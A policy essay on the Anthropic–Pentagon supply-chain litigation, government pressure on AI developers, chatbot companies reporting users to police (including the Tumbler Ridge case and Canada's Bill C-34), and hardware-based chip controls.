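The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Both require the secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define the danger differently:

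| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the source might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

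On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. In her final ruling in August, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in a four-page memo that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other conduct made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin also held that § 3252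 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

Test results helped Anthropic here. Michael had claimed that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but did not explain why its own tests would miss this. A good testing record therefore makes it harder for officials to invent a danger later, provided the company can show it to a judge.

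The Washington court saw the case differently from the start, refusing in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and judges managing military procurement during a war. In September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes his finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the military needed.

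Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the two. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he rejected the clause. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

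The rulings are partly compatible, because § 4713 is broader and the Washington court was not reviewing the president's ban or the boycott. But they conflict over motive. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone didn't provoke the Pentagon, but weaker evidence that the public refusal played no part, given what Michael wrote about the press.

Each court's approach can also be abused. Under the Washington ruling, an official who wants to punish a critic can demand a contract term the critic is sure to reject, call it essential, and cite the rejection as the reason for acting. Under Lin's ruling, a supplier who expects to be excluded for a sound reason could complain to newspapers and then claim retaliation. The second problem seems easier to manage, because the government can still win by showing it would have made the same decision anyway.

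On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

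Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Some companies may go further than the law requires and drop Claude as a precaution, which would give Hegseth some of the boycott he had no authority to order. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors should assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

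### When a request becomes a threat

American officials may criticise a company harshly and ask it to change, but they may not threaten to use their powers in order to suppress speech they dislike. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance and banking regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, even though they concerned pressure on insurers and not on the NRA itself.

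Courts often consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive, but power matters a lot because people find it hard to ignore a request from someone who can punish them.

Suppose a governor objects to a chatbot's answer about his record. If he publishes his own figures and calls the answer wrong, he is trying to persuade. If the head of the state's testing agency makes the same complaint while reviewing the company's next model, the company will worry even if she never mentions the review. If she adds that a better answer would make the review go more smoothly, her offer is much like the one the NRA accused Vullo of making. A state attorney general who demands internal documents about the answer is harder to judge. Investigating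 misleading products is part of the job, but answering the demand is expensive even if the company has done nothing wrong.

*Vullo* also helps when officials describe their pressure as ordinary business. The government told Lin that its dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, not speech. She rejected this argument, citing the Supreme Court's refusal in *Vullo* to treat pressure on "business practices and relationships" as unrelated to speech.

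### Why a company may never sue

Anthropic was unusually well placed to go to court. Trump and Hegseth had announced its punishment publicly and attacked its politics in the same posts, which gave its lawyers evidence of motive. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises such posts along with the flimsy security claims. A more careful official would have applied pressure by phone, leaving no public evidence of motive. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits, and it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue if it did nothing.

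A developer waiting for approval of a new model has a lot to lose by suing the agency. Changing a few political answers might take its engineers a day, while refusing could delay a launch for months, and the agency could always find a technical reason for the delay. The developer will also need the agency's approval for its next model. Even a successful claim may bring no money. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Vullo*, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

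Users have even less chance of a remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed social-media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not seek an order against the officials, because they had not tied the pressure closely enough to their own injuries or shown that it was likely to harm them again. If a chatbot stopped discussing a minister's finances, a user would have trouble even finding out that the minister had contacted the company.

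### Safeguards in law and safeguards still missing

American law has parts of several safeguards. The additions in the right-hand column are proposals:

| Safeguard | What exists | What a statute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Wall between testers and buyers | A Pentagon rule on who assesses supply-chain risks | A ban on purchasing officials directing tests or seeing unpublished results |
| Log of official requests | No general duty to publish requests | A public log that both officials and companies fill in |
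| Written reasons | Written findings for supply-chain designations | Reasons for other sanctions, with the evidence shown to the company first |
| Protection for those who refuse | The First Amendment, and some protection for federal employees | A presumption of retaliation when a sanction follows a refusal |
| Limits on emergency powers | Findings of necessity and some court review | Expiry dates and a narrower definition of the danger |

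Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supply-chain risk before the secretary designates a company. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The Pentagon said that a reorganisation had moved the work to his office, but Lin found that it had broken its own rules. A testing law should bar anyone who is negotiating with a developer from assessing its models or instructing the people who assess them. Buyers still need to know whether a model is safe, so they should be able to read the published results and run their own tests openly. Separating the two offices can't stop a president who commands both, and CAISI belongs to the same department that controls exports, so the law also needs a way to expose instructions from senior officials.

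A public log of all official requests to delay, restrict, withdraw or change a model, including requests about its answers, would help limit pressure outside the testing rules. Each entry would give the date, the official's name, the request, the legal power behind it (or a statement that compliance was voluntary) and what the company did. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish the number of orders they receive from authorities, but this doesn't cover informal requests such as phone calls.

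Officials could leave a call out of the log, so the company should file its own entry with an independent body, and a court should be able to treat an official's failure to record a request as evidence of coercion. A frightened company might also keep quiet, though its employees could report the omission if the law protected them. Logging need not delay urgent warnings. An agency that learns on a Friday night of a way around a model's safeguards could call the developer at once and file the entry on Monday, with the technical details sealed until the developer has fixed the problem. Publication within 30 days would be reasonable for most other requests. The log would have made little difference to Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth, who announced his demands publicly, but it would show what officials asked OpenAI to change during its talks with Washington in June and July.

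**Written reasons.** Hegseth stated in writing that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. A statute should require the official to name the alternatives and explain why each would fail. When the company receives the reasons also matters. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court ruled that the government must give a company the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless the government can show urgency. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. The same court still found that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly, because the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards.

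The Washington ruling protects a company's criticism of the government but does little for a company that quietly refuses a demand. Congress could require an agency that punishes a developer within a year of such a refusal to prove that it would have acted anyway. This rule should cover investigations, security labels, delayed approvals and bans that reach a company's other customers. It should exempt ordinary decisions not to buy or renew, to avoid the government having to keep suppliers it no longer wants. Federal law already protects most civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and a testing statute should extend this protection to outside evaluators.

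**Emergency and export powers.** Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Section 4713 lets an official act before notifying the company if national security is urgently at stake, and it sets no fixed deadline for the notice. The deadlines and prompt hearing proposed for emergency orders against a model would work equally well for these designations and for export controls on a single company. Section 3252 also restricts court review, but a Lawfare essay argues that the restriction cannot protect an action that goes beyond the statute, and Judge Lin did review the designation.

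Congress could also limit both supply-chain laws to concealed interference and require evidence that the particular supplier has attempted it or is likely to. A company that states its restrictions in the contract is not concealing them, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else if it objects. Exempting American companies altogether would be a mistake, because an American supplier could hide a backdoor in a model as easily as a foreign one.

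## Monitoring users and reporting them to the police

Developers monitor how people use a model after release because earlier tests cannot show who will use it or for what. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, and staff read some of the ones it flags. The company closes some accounts and, in a few cases, tells the police. Unlike capability testing, this monitoring requires access to users' conversations. Companies do most of it under their own policies, and Canada's parliament is now deciding how much of it to put into law.

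### From the chat window to the sheriff

A Florida case from 2026 went through every stage. In March a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. His messages turned into threats, including a plan to wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and to shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), such a conversation goes through roughly these steps:

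1. Automated systems flag it. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on.
3. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
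4. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date.

APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated system sent the analyst's messages to the company's reviewers, and that the company then told the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest in May. In August the analyst pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats. He received eight years' probation and no prison term, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

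The case is good evidence that a report can help, mainly because the police could check it. The woman had saved screenshots of the man's harassing messages, so detectives didn't have to rely on what he had typed to ChatGPT. It is still unclear how close he came to violence. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. The records contained only the man's messages, so the officer who read them could not see ChatGPT's replies.

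Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported a user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school (CP24, 2026). About 25 other people were hurt, and she took her own life. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed an account of hers in June 2025 without telling the police.

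O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff had considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had also used a second account.

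OpenAI had started loosening its criteria for police referrals before the attack, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made over 200 police referrals, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

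The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's silence was to blame for the deaths, as politicians in British Columbia said. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, which could mean anything from a detailed plan to a story. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's chats, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. No one knows what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

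Two official inquiries may help. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, the attacker's access to weapons, and the availability of mental health care (JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is contesting the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

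### What Canada's bill would require

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It covers large social media services and chatbots, and creates a Digital Safety Commission to regulate them. The text published by the Parliament of Canada does not require chatbot companies to report violent users, despite the demands that followed the shooting. It also states that nothing in the act requires companies to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require them to block uploads of child sexual abuse material.

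The commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Chatbot companies must publish their own criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, and report how many times they did so and which forces they notified. When a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

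British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September she asked Ottawa to also change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Other critics think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times column *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that the crisis services could include the RCMP. The clause gives little support for this, since it directs the user to a service and doesn't send the conversation to anyone.

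The guidelines are a better reason for concern. They would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. Suspecting a risk is a much lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible". The commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking other parts of the act, so companies may treat the guidelines as orders and report anything doubtful. The commission must consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines, but it could lower the standard later without a vote in parliament.

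The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

### Preventing violence and leaving lawful users alone

Therapists face a similar choice. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect the person threatened, even if that means breaking confidentiality. APPSO compares the Florida report to this duty, and notes that American law allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to.

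The comparison supports some kind of duty to report, since a developer that has read a credible plan to kill a named woman can hardly ignore it. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding whether to report. OpenAI's reviewers know only what a stranger has typed, and the company has hundreds of millions of users. A novelist plotting a murder, a defence lawyer testing a client's story or a student of terrorism may type sentences that look alarming out of context. People with a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that causes unwanted thoughts of hurting others may do the same, although the thoughts frighten them and they have no wish to act on them.

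If such people expect a visit from the police, some of them will stop asking for help, and so will some people who really are dangerous. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for chatbots. OpenAI gave it some weight in an earlier policy, described in *Helping people when they need it most*. Under that policy, OpenAI referred threats to others but did not refer cases of self-harm, because of the "uniquely private nature" of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

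A developer can also restrict answers without reporting anyone. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). This makes ChatGPT less useful to historians, but a less detailed answer harms them far less than an investigation would.

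### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier makes a huge number of mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 10,000 are planning serious violence. The classifier catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

- It catches 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900 planners and misses 100.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,990,000 = 999,990 other people.
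- The total is 1,009,890 people, of whom 9,900, or about 1%, are real cases.

A company that sent every flag to the police would therefore report about 100 innocent people for each person planning violence. If only 1,000 of the billion were planning violence, only about one in 1,000 of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

Human review helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the planners they see and wrongly pass on 1% of the innocent people. The company can also raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only conversations with stronger signs. Suppose the classifier then catches 70% of planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other people.

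| Method | Planners passed on | Innocent people passed on | Share who are planners | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% | 100 |
| Classifier, then review | 8,910 | About 10,000 | 47% | 1,090 |
| Higher threshold alone | 7,000 | About 10,000 | 41% | 3,000 |
| Higher threshold, then review | 6,300 | About 100 | 98% | 3,700 |

The last row looks best for civil liberties, but it leaves 3,700 planners undetected, and after an attack by any one of them politicians would demand a lower threshold. The row's figures are also too optimistic. The innocent people whom a strict classifier flags are the ones who sound most like killers, so reviewers will make more mistakes about them. If reviewers wrongly passed on 10% of them, the police would receive reports on about 1,000 innocent people, and the share of planners among those reported would drop to 86%.

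It would take about 105 full-time reviewers a year to check the million flags from the original classifier at ten minutes each. A company under pressure to cut that cost may give each case only two minutes, which would make the reviewers' judgement much less reliable.

OpenAI's actual figure of about 200 referrals a quarter is far below the number in any row of the table. Violent planners may be rarer than in the example, the company's threshold for referral may be very high, or its systems may miss most violent planners. OpenAI did not publish how many conversations it flagged, how many its staff read, or how many referrals turned out to be justified, so readers can't determine which explanation is right from this figure alone.

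### Adding "extremism" to the list

Suppose a government also tells the company to flag extremism, and 1% of users, or 10 million people, lawfully say something that fits the official definition. Extremism is a vaguer idea than planning a murder, so the classifier is less accurate. It catches 90% of those 10 million and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That makes 9 million correct flags and 9.9 million mistaken ones, or 18.9 million in all. Reviewing them would take nearly 2,000 people a full year. Even if all 10,000 people planning violence were flagged, they would be about one in 1,900 flagged users.

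Even a perfect classifier would flag 10 million people who had broken no law. Human review would offer them little protection, because the reviewer would only confirm that they had said what the classifier found. Police forces cannot investigate them all, so officials would have to choose among them. They could pick the organisers of a strike or the supporters of a rival party, and justify each choice with a genuine flag. A monitoring system tied to the official definition would have started flagging Alexei Navalny's supporters after the Russian court's ruling against his organisations, without any change to the software.

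It would also be hard to determine who was responsible for a wrongful arrest. Sania and colleagues found that surveillance systems split among several organisations can escape oversight because each organisation answers for only part of the system. Here the government would write the definition, the company would flag the user and the police would make the arrest, so each could blame another.

Canada's bill lists "terrorism or violent extremism content" among its seven kinds of harmful content (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-34*, 2026), but for chatbots that category concerns what the service tells users. The guidelines on notifying the police cover only death and serious bodily harm. Parliament should write that limit into the act so that a later commission can't loosen it.

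### Identity checks for powerful models

The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account is the best argument for checking users' identities, because a ban does little if the banned person can return with a new email address. Identity checks also let a developer give its strongest hacking tools only to security professionals. Since 2025 OpenAI has required government-issued ID from some organisations before they can use its most advanced models through its programming interface.

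Verifying users' identities reduces their anonymity, though many have already lost part of it by paying with a card or giving a phone number. A verified name reduces it further, because it ties every question about an illness, a crime or a minister's finances to a particular person. Verification also makes it easier to deny access selectively. If Anthropic had held everyone's passport details when the export controls arrived in June 2026, Americans could have kept their access to Fable, but the government would have had a way to cut off any nationality it chose.

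Canada is debating a related measure, Bill C-34, which would bar under-16s from having social media accounts unless a service wins an exemption. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to approve most adults from their search and posting history, while people close to 16 would have to provide photo ID or a face scan. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that some members of parliament have admitted to concerns about compulsory age checks. The bill has a good rule that companies may use the data only to check age and must destroy it once the check is complete.

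An identity check for AI models can't copy that rule exactly, because a ban works only if the developer can recognise the person later. A separate organisation could check the ID and give the developer a code that stays the same for that person but doesn't contain a name. The developer could then ban the code, and the police would need a court order to learn whose it was. The check should apply only to dangerous functions, such as writing working attacks on software, so that people can still ask about politics or medicine without showing ID. These measures wouldn't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it privately.

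### Which safeguards protect users

**A narrow list of reportable threats** is the most important safeguard, because every other safeguard applies to whatever is on the list. A reasonable list would include only credible threats to kill or seriously injure someone in the near future. Reports of child sexual abuse material can go through a separate channel. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026 to an American clearing house that reviews them before sending them to the police. This is not a precedent for reporting violent talk on the same scale, because the images are themselves illegal and nobody has to predict what the user will do.

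**Warrants for records** limit what the police learn after a report. The company should send the threatening messages with enough of both sides of the conversation to make sense of them, and a judge should decide whether the police may see the rest. This protection matters more as requests for user data increase. Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' conversations and files 75 times in the second half of 2025 and 146 times in the following six months. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. A company can also refuse a request or have nothing to hand over. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data for only one. But a company may volunteer records without a warrant under quiet pressure, so voluntary disclosures need to meet the same narrow definition of an emergency.

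Deleting records quickly protects people from future governments, which can't search deleted records. But investigators in 2026 needed to know what OpenAI's staff had seen in June 2025. A law could require companies to delete dismissed flags within, say, 30 days, but keep the records behind bans and police reports for a year or two. Bill C-34 has a similar rule for social media, but not for chatbots. Social media services must keep removed content that incites violence for one year, then destroy it unless a court or the police require otherwise.

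Notice and appeal work for bans, but they work poorly for police reports. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a policy page updated in July 2026, says only that the company "may" notify users of a sanction, although they can appeal. Someone whom the company has reported to the police may never find out. Warning a person who is about to attack would be reckless, but the secrecy need not be permanent. Bill C-34 forbids social media companies to mention a police report when they tell users what they did about flagged content, and it sets no end date for this secrecy. A better rule would require notice after 90 days unless a judge extended the delay, so that an innocent person could ask the police and the company to correct their files.

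**Detailed published counts** would reveal function creep. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027. They should give the number of conversations flagged, read and referred to the police, the type of threat, and how many referrals the police found baseless. A sudden rise in referrals with no rise in confirmed threats would suggest that the company had lowered its threshold or that somebody had widened the list of what gets reported. Bill C-34 would make the number of police notifications public in most cases but withhold the circumstances of each one, so it should at least require totals by type of threat.

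A developer can also study how people use a model without identifying anyone. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar conversations together. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal a new type of fraud or show that a classifier keeps wrongly flagging novelists. It cannot find one person planning a shooting, so it can reduce individual monitoring but not replace it. A government could misuse even these summaries by asking which towns were discussing a strike, so the developer should refuse to break down political topics by place.

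## Controls built into chips and data centres

A developer can monitor its own chatbot but can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines, and outsiders can't easily see what a company trains in private. Controls built into chips could reveal some of this activity, at least when it needs a great deal of computing power. They could also give a government leverage over every university, company and foreign country that depends on the chips.

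### Why regulators look to chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped and installed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. A frontier developer typically uses over 100,000 advanced chips. Yet high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and most of them come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC. A rule about these chips can therefore cover frontier training without affecting phones, cars or ordinary laptops.

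The best-known case for governing AI through chips is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. It argues that governments can detect large concentrations of chips, count them and deny people access to them, but can't easily do the same with data or algorithms.

Smuggling gives regulators a more immediate reason to want controls built into chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

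Chip controls can help find smuggled hardware and very large projects, but they are poor at detecting misuse of a finished model, such as by a criminal who has downloaded one. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for under 20 cents. No threshold for large training runs would catch that.

### What each mechanism reveals and controls

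| Mechanism | What it reveals | What power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | To find smuggled chips, or to track a customer's equipment |
| Usage report | How much work a chip has done, and when | To detect large training runs, including lawful ones a company wants to keep secret |
| Signed proof of what ran | Which program or model was on the chip | To confirm a developer's claims, or to insist on approved models |
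| Limit on linking chips | How many chips work together | To prevent chosen customers from training large models |
| Licence or remote shutdown | Whether the owner still has permission | To turn off chosen customers' computers |

**Location checks** rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds comes from at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without moving the key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen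 but not neighbouring data centres from each other.

A usage report comes from a meter that counts a chip's operations. The report contains no data or code, but a rival who saw the figures could work out when a company started training its next model.

To prove what it ran, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software or model and signs it. Changing a single number in a model changes the whole fingerprint, so users could evade a ban on particular fingerprints by making trivial changes. A government that wanted to censor models this way would have to allow only approved fingerprints. A state that already keeps a register of approved chatbots, as China does, could in principle require that chips run nothing else.

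**Limits on linking chips** could restrict the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting those connections, so that a chip communicates only with chips it recognises and a regulator can cap the size of the group. A customer under the cap could still run models and train small ones. These limits would be less effective if developers learned to train large models over slower connections.

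A licence is the most powerful of these controls. The chip works normally only while it holds a valid, signed permission, and it slows down or stops when the permission expires. This happens even without an internet connection, so the owner can't avoid it by taking the chip offline. A remote shutdown command works faster, but only if the chip can receive it.

### Shutting out critics and rivals

Sastry and his co-authors warned in the same paper that badly designed computing controls could threaten privacy and centralise power. Vipra, also in 2024, objected that a government could use them to exclude its critics or rivals. An official could do this with very little effort, by letting a critic's licence lapse or setting a lower linking limit for a company whose competitor had friends in the cabinet. A chip licence can expire without anyone's cooperation, whereas the US government had to send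 Anthropic a letter in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of its models, and the company carried out the order.

Gomes would put safeguards in hardware instead of restricting open-weight models, and is mainly concerned with how restrictions would affect whole countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Countries outside this group rely on open-weight models that they can adapt and run themselves. Gomes argues that restricting the models would make these countries more dependent on a few foreign suppliers and push some users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services.

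Gomes proposes three starting rules. Chips would keep a signed log of every training run above a threshold, the most capable models would run only on registered machines, and chips would have to check in regularly or lose some of their functions. He says the rules would not restrict what people can train or how they use it. That is true of the log but not of the other two rules. If a frontier model can run only on registered machines, people can't freely copy it, so there is much less reason to release its weights. And whoever receives the check-ins can disable some functions of a customer's chips by rejecting their check-ins.

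American export rules already depend on where the customer is. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a hardware supplier who feared "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had passed every check now faced another round of checks. He still supported measures to weed out bad customers, and was willing to install location software if it helped his customers get approval. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument for hardware controls. If an honest customer in Malaysia can prove that its chips haven't moved, the United States has less reason to restrict the whole country.

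In reply to the fear of surveillance, they accept that careless designs could help governments spy on people and suppress legitimate activity, but consider it unclear how much the mechanisms would add to the surveillance states already carry out. This is a fair reply for usage meters. A government that wants to read a dissident's messages can tap a network or order a cloud company to hand them over, and it would learn very little more from a count of operations. The reply is less convincing for signed proofs, which could show who runs a forbidden model at home. It doesn't answer the objection about exclusion, because few governments can currently turn off a computer in somebody else's building, let alone in another country.

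Harsh controls may also fail because they encourage evasion. Sastry and colleagues, whom Gomes quotes, expect people to evade computing controls most when the controls severely reduce their access or privacy. A location check that reveals only the country gives an honest company little reason to tamper with it.

### The precedent of telephone interception

Telephone companies have built interception functions into their networks for decades so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. In Greece, unknown intruders used such functions to spy on the government. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Ericsson's telephone exchanges at Vodafone Greece included software for duplicating calls, but Vodafone hadn't bought the system for managing and recording authorised wiretaps. From August 2004, the intruders used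 hidden software on the exchanges to turn on duplication for about 100 phones and send copies of the calls to prepaid mobiles. Their targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice.

Nobody noticed the wiretaps until early 2005, when an update to the intruders' software caused some text messages to fail and Ericsson investigated. Vodafone then removed the software before the police could trace the prepaid phones. Greek officials had never authorised these wiretaps, and Vodafone thought the wiretapping function was inactive. A dormant shutdown function in a chip would carry the same risk of being activated by intruders, even if a government sincerely promised not to use it.

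A 1994 law requires American telecom carriers to provide interception functions. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had stolen call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use that surveillance information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The public statements don't show that the hackers used the wiretap functions to listen to calls, so this is weaker evidence than the Greek case that attackers can take over such functions, but it is good evidence that they can steal the related records. A government register of where every advanced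 chip is and who uses it would attract the same kind of attacker.

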